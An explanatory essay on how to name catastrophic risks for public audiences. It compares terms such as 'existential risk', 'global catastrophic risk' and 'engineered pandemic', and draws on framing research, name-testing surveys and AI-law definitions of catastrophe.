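# Naming Catastrophic Risks for the Public: Precise Terms, Sound Bites and Framing Effects

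## What a term for a catastrophe has to convey

"Risks from advanced biotechnology" is one name specialists use for the danger of an engineered pandemic, meaning a pandemic caused by a pathogen that people have made or altered. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that someone could use such technology to kill more than half of the world's population, and perhaps to drive humanity to extinction. People hearing the phrase for the first time may not realise it refers to this danger, because "biotechnology" covers many other things. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has a web page on the benefits and risks of biotechnology that discusses the rapid Covid-19 vaccines as well as weapons, "designer babies" and gene drives, which can alter or kill off a whole species.

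The phrase may suggest something else to people in a policy office. The Hoover Institution (2025), a research centre at Stanford University, lists "fear of the fear" of biotechnology among the ways the United States could lose its lead in the field. For a reader with that worry, part of the risk is having too little biotechnology.

People in several professions choose these names. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), scholars began to study human extinction and global catastrophes methodically about two decades ago. Their field, called Existential Risk Studies, aims among other things to identify existential risks (roughly, the chance of extinction or some other permanent ruin) and catastrophic ones. Its ideas have since reached popular books and reports from the UN Secretary-General. Campaigners, philanthropists and officials name the same dangers. The signatories of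 a Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) statement on AI and biology included the head of the Center for AI Safety, a former White House science official, public health researchers and staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work against pandemics. AI companies also name these dangers in their safety policies, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test their models for.

Different audiences need different things from a name. Legislators need a term with clear limits, so that they know what a bill would cover. Journalists need a few words that fit a headline and that readers will understand without explanation. Members of the public may never get an explanation. Boersma and Gremmen (2018) point out in *Genomics?* that nobody has time to study every technology they come across, so people usually hear the name before any details, and often hear only the name.

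Some evidence suggests that a disease can need different names for different audiences. Sinaceur, Heath and Cole (2005), in *Emotional and Deliberative Reactions to a Public Crisis*, studied France during the mad cow disease scare. People ate less beef in the months after many newspaper articles had used the label "Mad Cow", while articles with the scientific labels made no difference. The pattern was reversed in a government bureaucracy that dealt with the disease. Newspapers may well use the vivid name more when the news is worse, so the field data cannot establish whether the label itself reduced beef consumption. In a laboratory study, however, the Mad Cow label led people to choose based on their emotional reactions alone.

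### Four tasks of a term

A term for a catastrophe should meet four requirements. It should pick out the right events, so that speaker and listener count the same things as examples. It should give people the right idea of how the harm happens. It should be easy to remember. And people should like it, or at least not recoil from it or laugh at it.

The name "swine flu" stuck in 2009, and everyone knew which outbreak it referred to. But it made people think of pigs, when the virus was passing from person to person. Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization said in a radio interview carried by WFDD that Egypt essentially killed all of its pigs because people there thought the animals were the cause. The families who raised them lost food and income.

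Six years later WHO (2015) issued advice on naming new diseases. It recommends plain words that describe the symptoms, together with the pathogen if it is known. It advises against using places, people's names, animals, occupations and words that "incite undue fear", such as "unknown", "fatal" and "epidemic". It also recommends choosing a name quickly, because a bad one is hard to change once it has spread online. The advice about fear is awkward for anyone who believes that a pathogen or an AI system could kill everyone, because they think that a good deal of fear is warranted and that a calm name would mislead.

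In other fields too, a technically accurate term can fail to give the public the right idea. Some experts prefer "climate change" to "global warming" on technical grounds. But Boersma and Gremmen cite research in which people linked "global warming" more readily to melting ice and more often attributed the melting to human activity, so the less exact term gave them a better picture. Experts found "genetic manipulation" accurate, since to manipulate is to control, but the public thought it implied something underhand, and its users changed it to "genetic modification".

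The name "swine flu" suggested that people caught the disease from pigs, but doctors and reporters could correct that impression by pointing to patients who had never been near a farm. No one has seen human extinction, so most listeners have only the impression they get from the term used for it.

### Terms, descriptions, sound bites and misreadings

A *term* is a short name for a risk. A *description* is the sentence or two that says what the term covers. A *sound bite* is a phrase or sentence short enough for others to remember and quote whole. Sound bites often contain a term, but many are complete claims ("this could kill everyone"), which listeners can dispute in a way they can't dispute a name. A *misreading* occurs when a listener takes a term to mean something other than what the speaker meant.

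Misreading a term is harder to notice than not knowing it. Boersma and Gremmen explain misreading with categorisation theory, a psychological account in which people place an unfamiliar thing in the nearest category they know, then apply to it what they know and feel about that category. Experts have finer categories, so they classify things differently. Someone who does not know what a tuner is may reasonably class a computer screen as a television.

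Boersma and Gremmen's main case is genomics. In plant breeding, genomics means reading a plant's genes to see early on whether an ordinary cross has produced the wanted traits. Breeders insert nothing artificially, and Greenpeace, which opposes genetic manipulation, has promoted the method as an alternative to it. Dutch respondents in an earlier study reacted to genomics much as people react to genetic manipulation, and some used that phrase unprompted. They did not know what genomics was, yet they answered the questions as if they did, so a confident reply is not evidence that a listener has understood a term. Boersma and Gremmen argue mostly from existing literature and ran no experiment of their own, so their explanation of the Dutch answers is plausible but not demonstrated.

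### Same facts in new words, or different facts first

Researchers often call all such influences "framing". Druckman (2001), in *Implications of Framing Effects*, observed that scholars of everything from jury decisions to social movements use the word, and that it tends to lack a consistent definition. Two kinds of framing need to be distinguished here.

A *wording effect* is a change in people's answers when the same facts or question are worded or formatted differently. The best-known example is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes as lives saved, and a second group of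 155 read them as deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

The two rows describe the same choice. If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, and the gamble also saves 200 people on average (one third of 600). Support for the certain option still fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths.

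Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which here depends on the wording. Readers either start from 600 deaths and count the people saved, or start from no deaths and count the people lost. Each further life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. Saving the first 200 people therefore feels worth more than a third of saving 600, which favours the certain option. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, losing the first 400 feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble. People also give likely outcomes somewhat less weight than their probability justifies, which makes a certain loss seem even worse compared with a probable one.

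The respondents were students who filled in short classroom questionnaires about an imaginary disease. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. In every case, the wording changed which of two remedies people chose. Nobody had to judge how likely the outbreak was, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether different words would make people believe in a danger they doubt.

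The same fact can also be stated in different units. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives the example of a politician who can say that 100 families lose their homes each day or that 36,500 do each year.

An *emphasis frame* is the choice of which aspect of a subject to put first. A campaigner who opens with the jobs AI may take and one who opens with human extinction are both talking about AI, but they are giving people different facts. Their audiences can respond differently without being inconsistent, because a person can sensibly care more about one of those harms or find it more likely. Tversky and Kahneman compare a wording effect, in which the facts stay the same, to an error of perception that makes two mountains seem to swap heights as the viewer moves.

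New names for a risk often fall between these two cases. "Swine flu" and the virus's technical label, H1N1, referred to the same outbreak in 2009, so a difference in how people reacted to them would count as a wording effect. But "swine" also emphasized the disease's link to pigs over its other aspects.

### How researchers test words

In a *split-sample experiment*, researchers randomly choose which wording each respondent sees. The groups should therefore be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from random variation, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

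*How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 285 people. One group of 139 read eight sentences with terms from UN climate reports, such as "mitigation", "adaptation" and "tipping point". The other 146 read plainer versions. For five of the eight terms, the researchers kept the term and added a short description, so that "tipping points" became "tipping points where it is too late to stop climate change". They replaced the other three. Respondents rated how easy each term was to understand and then defined it in their own words. Two coders, who did not know which version each person had read, marked the definitions right, partly right or wrong.

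*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans using a *MaxDiff* survey, a type of *Best-Worst Scaling* that ranks many items against one another. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, seeing each message a little over three times on average.

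Four messages make six possible pairs, and once a person has named the best and the worst in a MaxDiff survey, only the order of the middle two remains unknown. Respondents also cannot call everything "very important", as they can on a rating scale. However, the scores are purely relative. Sawtooth Software, which sells tools for these surveys, describes scores that range from 0 to 100 and add up to 100. Eighteen equally effective messages would each score about 5.6 on that scale, whether they were all powerful or all feeble, so the winning message can still leave everyone unmoved.

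### Liking, understanding, believing and acting

MaxDiff respondents say which message they find compelling. That judgement is close to liking the message, and it may not match the message's effect on them. Researchers need to measure separately whether people understand a phrase, believe its warning and do anything afterwards.

Reinsberg and colleagues measured understanding and intended action in the same people. The plainer wordings improved understanding overall, as rated by both respondents and coders, though not for every term. Fewer people misread a term by giving it the meaning it has outside climate science. However, respondents' intention to behave sustainably did not rise. The sample was so small that the study would probably have missed a modest effect, and most respondents were young and well educated. The behaviours on the questionnaire, such as using less disposable tableware,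 had little to do with the terms in the sentences. Clearer words could still affect action in other settings, but the result counts against expecting action to follow from comprehension.

A much larger experiment also found that strengthening belief can fail to increase action. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on climate change with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. These were short exercises and texts, most of them more involved than a change of wording, and a control group read a literary passage instead. The exercise that made climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Material meant to stir negative emotion had the largest effect on willingness to share climate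 information on social media, raising it by 12.1%. To measure action, the researchers offered participants a tedious number-screening task in which each completed page paid for a real tree. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of trees, and several appeared to reduce it, including the negative-emotion material.

Part of that drop may come from the length of the interventions. Those that lowered tree planting were also the longest, so they may have left people less time to plant trees. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other interventions showed a positive effect, though some of the negative effects remained.

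Several of the same researchers also compared liberals and conservatives, in an experiment with 51,224 people in 60 countries. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) reports that liberals believed in climate change more than conservatives did, by about a third of a standard deviation, and supported climate policy more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. There was no statistically significant difference in the number of trees the two groups planted.

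## Extinction, existential risk and catastrophic risk

People who warn of the worst disasters mostly use three terms: extinction risk, existential risk and global catastrophic risk. *Extinction risk* is the chance that every human dies. Most listeners can probably work that out from the words alone.

*Existential risk* is a wider term, and its meaning is harder to guess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he used the term for a risk that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he kept almost the same definition and sorted existential risks into four classes. The classes are defined in terms of what he calls technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that a civilisation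 could feasibly achieve.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, for example because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there in a way that wastes most of what it could have had, and cannot put this right. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without consciousness replace people, leaving a rich world with nobody to enjoy it.
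- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later loses them for ever.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, not only *Homo sapiens*. He would not necessarily call it a catastrophe if people altered themselves with technology until biologists no longer classed them as human, and he thinks the change could be very desirable. He also thinks that permanently ruling it out might itself be an existential catastrophe. Many people would call the change itself a catastrophe, and few of them would guess that an expert warning of "existential risk" might hold the opposite view.

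Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential risk depends partly on values. Whether humanity has died out or stagnated is a factual question, but calling a future "flawed" or "ruined" requires a judgement about what is worth having. Two people could therefore agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether it amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The definition is also ambiguous about one much-discussed AI scenario, in which a superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) kills everyone and survives. The machine would be intelligent and would have come from Earth, so someone reading the definition literally could argue that Earth-originating intelligent life had survived. Bostrom still listed a superintelligence that annihilates humankind among his extinction scenarios in 2002. A speaker who means that everyone will die can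 avoid this ambiguity by saying "extinction".

*Global catastrophic risk* is the chance of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, admit that the term "lacks a sharp definition" and use examples to set its limits. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage is too small to count, while an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion counts even if it spares some region of the world. They deliberately leave the thousandfold range in between vague. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, turned the upper example into a threshold by restating the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage "or more".

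Global catastrophes have happened many times. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples include the Black Death, the 1918 influenza pandemic, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Speakers can therefore point to a precedent when they warn of a global catastrophe, but not when they warn of extinction. Pandemic specialists also use a narrower term, global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), for catastrophes with a biological cause.

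Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. Calling extinction a global catastrophe is therefore accurate, although some critics regard "catastrophe" as a euphemism in this context.

### A plague, a tyranny and a war

The differences between the terms are easiest to see in particular cases.

| Event | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Global catastrophe? |
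|---|---|---|---|
| A plague kills 99% of people | No | Only if the survivors never recover | Yes |
| A tyranny rules the whole world permanently | No | Yes | Yes |
| A war kills a billion people and humanity recovers | No | No | Yes |

About eight billion people are alive, so a plague that killed 99% of them would leave some 80 million. Whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what those survivors and their descendants managed to do. Bostrom expects people would eventually rebuild even if global civilisation collapsed completely, and he thinks anyone who predicts otherwise needs to explain what would stop them. In his earlier paper, he suggested that survivors might be held back by a lack of the easily mined coal, oil and minerals that earlier generations used to build an industrial society. However, surviving records of modern technology could make rebuilding easier. Since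 nobody alive at the time would learn the outcome, two experts could agree on the death toll and still disagree about whether the plague was existential.

In a similar case, which Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last 1% would prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

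The distinction between "existential" and "global catastrophic" makes most sense to people who agree with Parfit. Someone who takes the more common view may find it callous to say that a plague that kills more than seven billion people "would not be existential".

A permanent tyranny counts as existential because it lasts, even if it kills very few people. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade as "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover from it. A repressive world government that made itself permanently stable would, in his view, be an existential catastrophe. He thought advanced surveillance or mind control might make such a government possible.

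Listeners could easily miss that existential risks include outcomes humanity would survive, because "existential" sounds as if it is about whether people exist. Bostrom and Cirkovic's description of these risks as "terminal" in intensity has the same problem. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that a reader with an ordinary dictionary would take "terminal" to mean human extinction. Bostrom and Cirkovic also use it for survivable outcomes that permanently and drastically reduce people's quality of life.

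The war in the table kills a hundred times as many people as Bostrom and Cirkovic's influenza pandemic, but it isn't existential, because humanity recovers. Bostrom added that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable or minor. But a listener who knows only that "existential" is the word for the gravest risks could reasonably conclude that a speaker who says the war isn't existential does not take it very seriously.

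### "Existential" as a word for extinction only

Some people who work on these risks want "existential risk" to mean only human extinction, as the term suggests. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, used it this way in a 2020 podcast interview, according to the blogger jbkjr's *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*. Critch uses "societal-scale risks" for the other outcomes that Bostrom includes, such as a world stuck forever in a bad political system.

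Critch's main reason is that people can agree more easily on what extinction is than on which futures would be as bad. He also does not want researchers who work on the other outcomes to divide over whether their subject should be called existential. His usage also helps in discussions of AI, where arguments about values come up quickly. People will disagree about whether AI systems that make some people rich and others poor are serving humanity well, but they can put that argument aside and still ask whether AI will lead to human extinction.

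Even extinction has unclear cases. jbkjr wonders whether humanity would be extinct if everyone had replaced themselves with a digital copy of their own mind. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects defining an existential catastrophe simply as the extinction of the human species. She argues that humanity is bound to die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. If people lasted as long as physics allowed, their extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that should affect decisions now, but dying out early would be.

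Greaves's objection matters for a philosophical definition, and Bostrom addressed it in his 2013 definition with the word "premature". The objection matters much less for a public warning, because nobody who hears about extinction from a pandemic or an AI system will think the speaker means the end of the universe. Critch's usage seems safer for the public, but permanent tyranny would then need another name, and "societal-scale risk" could just as well describe a recession.

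The US Congress also chose the narrow meaning in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A researcher who uses Bostrom's broader definition could therefore testify to a congressional committee about permanent tyranny as an existential risk, although the Act's definition excludes it. Permanent tyranny would probably count as a global catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

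The U.S. Congress did not specify a number of deaths in that definition. An earlier bill covered events that would harm, set back "or destroy" civilisation, and the final version left out "destroy". The change probably makes no legal difference, since destroying civilisation would also harm it, but someone who reads only the final text may picture something milder.

The Act also defines a combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", more broadly than either "global catastrophic" or "existential" suggests. The term includes any threat that may cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, even without significant harm to civilisation. An official could therefore follow the Act's definition and still use a phrase containing the word "existential" for an event that most people would survive.

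### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Without the word "global", the legal term "catastrophic" could cover a much smaller disaster, such as a bad hurricane. The same US Act defines a "catastrophic incident" as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations or severe disruption "in an area".

States that regulate AI have set numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, so an incident could count as a catastrophe without any deaths.

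California's threshold for "catastrophic risk" changed while legislators were working on the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as more than 100 people, but by September 2025 the committee was describing a version with more than 50. Anyone who had learned the term from the earlier draft would have been wrong by a factor of two a few months later, and could not have known it from the term itself.

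New York's new AI law differs from California's in both its main term and its threshold. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the main term as "critical harm", with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its comparison table shortens California's definition to "50+ deaths or $1B in damages", which leaves out serious injuries.

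In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repeals and replaces the earlier article. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the change brings some key definitions into line with California's. Like California, New York now uses the term "catastrophic risk", with a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

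These numbers are tiny by the standards of people who study global catastrophes. The earthquake that Bostrom and Cirkovic considered too small to count as one has a death toll 200 times California's threshold. Their influenza pandemic would kill 200,000 times as many people as the threshold, and human extinction about 160 million times as many.

There are good reasons for a low threshold. A court can count deaths and injuries, but it could hardly decide whether humanity had permanently lost its potential. A law that applied only after 10 million deaths would also be useless for preventing them. And because a threshold is a minimum, California's definition covers extinction as well as smaller disasters that meet the threshold.

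That overlap makes the misreading easy. Suppose a campaigner tells a state legislator that the law must deal with catastrophic risk from AI, and the legislator agrees. The campaigner is thinking of an engineered pandemic that kills most of the world's people, while the legislator is thinking of the bill's definition, which a single incident with 60 serious injuries would satisfy. Both are using the term correctly, and neither has reason to ask what the other means. The disagreement may only come out later, when they have to decide how much a precaution is worth. A company could also devote all its effort to incidents near the bottom of the range and truthfully report that it was managing catastrophic risk.

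Probabilities are especially easy to misread in this way. The phrase "a 10% risk of catastrophe" leaves out most of the information unless the size of the catastrophe is given. It could mean a 10% chance that an AI model will contribute to 51 serious injuries, which is a matter for safety engineers and insurers, or to 10 million deaths, which would be a national emergency.

The threshold for catastrophic risk in SB 53 affects local governments as well as AI companies. The California law overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A lower threshold means that more kinds of harm count as catastrophic, so the law can displace more local rules. A city council that wanted its own rule about AI incidents with a few dozen casualties would need to know that state law classifies some of these incidents as catastrophic.

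### How much people like the names

The definitions show what a careful speaker should mean by each term, but not how the public reacts to it. Manifund's *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, a funding appeal for research on the question, criticised advocates for mostly speculating about these names. The research organisation Rethink Priorities then ran three pilot studies. Two tested names for reducing global risks alongside names connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to help others.

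In Study 2, about 2,100 US adults rated names or ideas on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". They were randomly assigned to three groups. The 690 people in the first group saw only terms, such as "existential risk reduction", and were told to judge by the name without looking anything up. Another 696 saw only descriptions, and the remaining 710 saw each term with its description. Rethink Priorities weighted the answers to match the US adult population.

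"Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had the same description: a field that tries to reduce risks from threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and dangerous technologies "that place civilization at risk". People in the group that saw both term and description saw this text only once, under one of the two names, chosen at random. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the name.

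Without a description, "global catastrophic risk reduction" came just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving" and did at least moderately well in all three groups. Rethink Priorities draws no conclusion about whether it beat "existential risk reduction" when both had the same description. The study is therefore decent evidence that Americans do not mind the word "catastrophic", but much weaker evidence that "existential" puts them off.

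The shared description also limits what the comparison could show, because it mentions neither extinction nor permanent loss and so fits a global catastrophe better than an existential one. People who read it under the name "existential risk reduction" learned nothing from it about what makes a risk existential. Their ratings reflect how the name sounds, and they may have understood the term no better than before.

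People liked most names less on their own than with a description. The exceptions were "effective giving", "high impact giving" and "positive action", a vague phrase that the researchers had included for comparison. The other names did worse alone mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, probably because they could not tell what the name meant. The Dutch respondents who were asked about genomics had answered as if they knew what it was, but many of these Americans gave neutral answers, perhaps because the instructions said that they did not need to have heard of the terms. A low average for an unfamiliar name can thus come from people who have no opinion yet, and a sentence of explanation may be enough to win them over.

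"Longtermism" came last whether respondents saw the term, its description or both. The description called it the view that one of today's main moral priorities is to improve the long-term future, "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". Respondents chose it most often as their least favourite item and least often as their favourite. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may dislike an "-ism" because it sounds like an ideology, and that the description may have done poorly because it was abstract and pointed to a very distant future. The description of catastrophic risk reduction listed concrete dangers. Because the two descriptions differ in all these ways, the study cannot show which difference mattered. Advocates still disagree about whether longtermism belongs in public messages at all.

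In Study 3, about 1,200 UK adults rated names with their descriptions. This time the list included particular causes, such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness. On the seven-point scale, AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95 and effective giving 5.65. Pandemic preparedness did about as well as the top two. Longtermism was again last, at 4.75, but this is still above the midpoint, so the average respondent liked it slightly.

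Rethink Priorities also worked out how often a randomly chosen person would rate one item above another. AI safety would beat longtermism about 78% of the time and effective giving about 61% of the time. It would beat global catastrophic risk reduction only about 51% of the time, so the general name for catastrophes was about as popular as the one that names AI.

Respondents most often chose global catastrophic risk reduction as the topic they wanted to learn more about, with AI safety close behind. Relatively few chose pandemic preparedness, although people liked it. The researchers think that after Covid-19 many people may feel they know enough about pandemics. If so, a campaigner who talks about "pandemic preparedness" may get approval but little attention, and people may never hear that the danger includes engineered pandemics.

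Before publishing, Rethink Priorities tested whether outsiders could predict the results by posting six questions on Manifold, a site where people bet on the answers. The markets correctly predicted that Americans would prefer the term "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential security", and "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism". They got the other four questions wrong.

| Question | Market's favourite | Actual result |
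|---|---|---|
| Which would UK respondents like more? | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
| Which would UK respondents like more? | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Which would UK respondents like more? | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
| Which would more UK respondents want to learn about? | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |

The odds implied that the markets would get about four of the six questions right. But three of their four errors were the same mistake, since the bettors expected Britons to prefer effective altruism or giving over work on catastrophic risks. The results give campaigners a reason to test a name before trusting their own judgment, though six overlapping questions are too few to show that nobody can predict how the public will react. A later result, which surprised the same researchers, also supports testing.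 According to Manifund, messages containing the slogan "doing good better" did consistently worse than messages without it, and a second study found the same.

Rethink Priorities warns against relying heavily on its pilots. The samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences, and different descriptions could change the order; longtermism, for instance, might do better if described another way. Most respondents rated several items in a row, so they were probably comparing them, whereas people ordinarily tend to meet one name at a time. For later studies, the researchers planned to show each person a single version in a realistic advert and measure interest in signing up for a mailing list.

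## Advanced biotechnology: naming the technology or the event

"Existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad an outcome would be, whereas "risks from advanced biotechnology" names the tools that might cause a disaster but not the disaster itself. Specialists can infer what the disaster would be. 80,000 Hours uses "advanced biotechnology" and "engineered pandemic" side by side in its guide, but the surrounding text explains how the technology could lead to the pandemic. People who hear "risks from advanced biotechnology" in a speech may not get that explanation.

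### Medicines, crops and national rivalry

The UN Convention on Biological Diversity defines biotechnology as any technology that uses living things to make or change a product for some purpose, which includes brewing beer. The word "advanced" presumably excludes brewing but still covers gene therapy, genetically modified (GM) crops and the bacteria that make insulin for people with diabetes.

*Addressing semantic ambiguity in biotechnology* (Ancelin, Martins dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes a long dispute among experts over the definition of "biotechnology" and finds that newer terms, such as "synthetic biology" and "engineering biology", have no agreed meaning either. A campaigner would therefore gain little by replacing "advanced biotechnology" with one of them.

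For many Europeans, the most familiar controversy about biotechnology is over food. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006), which analysed a survey of 25,000 people across the European Union, found widespread support for medical and industrial biotechnology but general opposition to agricultural biotechnology in all but a few countries. Among people with settled views on GM food, 58% opposed it and 42% supported it. The term "biotechnology" therefore included a use that most Europeans disliked along with others that most of them liked. Americans saw GM food as much more beneficial and less risky than Europeans did, so the term may well bring different things to mind in Europe and the United States.

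Speakers can mistake this misreading for success. A listener who dislikes GM food may warmly agree that advanced biotechnology is dangerous, then lose interest on learning that the speaker wants stricter checks on who can buy synthetic DNA.

Other listeners may hear an attack on medicine. 80,000 Hours accepts that all the technologies involved have potential medical uses. Scientists have engineered viruses for gene therapy and vaccines, including some against Covid-19. Someone waiting for a gene therapy could reasonably take a warning about advanced biotechnology as an argument against the treatment, even if the speaker only wants to restrict a few kinds of experiment.

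People in policy circles worry about losing the lead in biotechnology partly for security reasons. The Hoover Institution argues that adversaries who thought the United States unprepared might be more willing to use biological weapons against it, and that Americans might have to rely on a hostile country for treatments. The name of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which reported in 2025, fits this concern and a fear of engineered disease equally well. The two concerns are compatible, since a country could lead in biotechnology and still forbid its most dangerous experiments. But an official who promises to "address the risks of advanced biotechnology" could mean spending more on the field, regulating it more tightly, or both.

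Many officials may know little about advanced biotechnology beyond its name. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank, thinks many politicians and policymakers are only vaguely aware of recent advances in editing and making genes, and that the public knows even less. It expects a "ChatGPT moment" in biotechnology, a comparison that could excite readers as easily as alarm them.

### What surveys show about the word

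No published experiment seems to have compared "risks from advanced biotechnology" with "engineered pandemics". The nearest evidence comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, in which respondents said whether they thought various technologies would improve their way of life over the next 20 years, have no effect or make things worse. From 1991 to 2005, half the sample answered about "biotechnology" and the other half about "genetic engineering", according to the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*.

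That is a split-sample experiment, and it could show which of the two terms made people more optimistic. But the report's table of trends combines the halves into one figure for each country and year, which hides any difference between them. In 2010 all respondents got the same question about "biotechnology and genetic engineering", which ended the comparison. Even a large difference would only have shown how people react to two names for a technology, not how they react when a speaker names the disaster instead.

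The 2010 survey offers some evidence that people find "biotechnology" hard to react to. In the EU, 53% of respondents were optimistic about it, 20% were pessimistic, 7% expected no effect and 20% didn't know, compared with 6% who didn't know about computers. The report suggests that many people had not yet made up their minds about biotechnology, or that they had trouble weighing its medical uses against its agricultural ones. If the second explanation is right, the word was too broad for some people to judge.

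Greenpeace's *Eurobarometer* (2010), a statement about the same survey, went much further, claiming that Europeans know very well how biotechnology differs from genetic engineering and strongly reject only genetic engineering. It cited the 61% who opposed developing GM food. But people can oppose GM food without opposing all genetic engineering, and the survey's optimism question had just merged the two names.

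People did distinguish between particular uses. In the survey, 55% favoured apples described as modified only with genes from the same species or from plants that breeders could cross with it, compared with 33% for apples with genes from elsewhere. Both kinds of apple are products of biotechnology, so using only that word would have hidden a difference that mattered to respondents.

### What "engineered pandemic" covers

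"Engineered pandemics" is shorter than "risks from advanced biotechnology" and also more exact, although shorter phrases are often less precise. "Pandemic" names the harm, a disease that spreads across the world, and "engineered" means that people created or modified the disease. Readers are unlikely to think the phrase refers to GM tomatoes or cancer drugs, as they might with the longer one.

The table shows how this term and three alternatives apply to some possible disasters and one real attack. The mirror bacteria in the last row are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary living things.

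| Event | Engineered pandemic? | Bioterrorism? | Pandemic? | GCBR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An altered flu virus escapes from a laboratory and kills 50 million people | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A sect releases a virus it has altered, which kills 50 million people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A flu virus from poultry kills 50 million people | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Letters containing anthrax kill five people | No | Yes | No | No |
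| Mirror bacteria escape and spread through soil worldwide | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |

"Engineered pandemic" excludes some disasters that people could cause with an unaltered germ. In 1977 a flu strain appeared that closely matched one from 1950, which 80,000 Hours considers consistent with a faulty vaccine trial. If a trial was the cause, people started the outbreak without engineering anything. The same would be true if someone stole a natural smallpox sample and released it.

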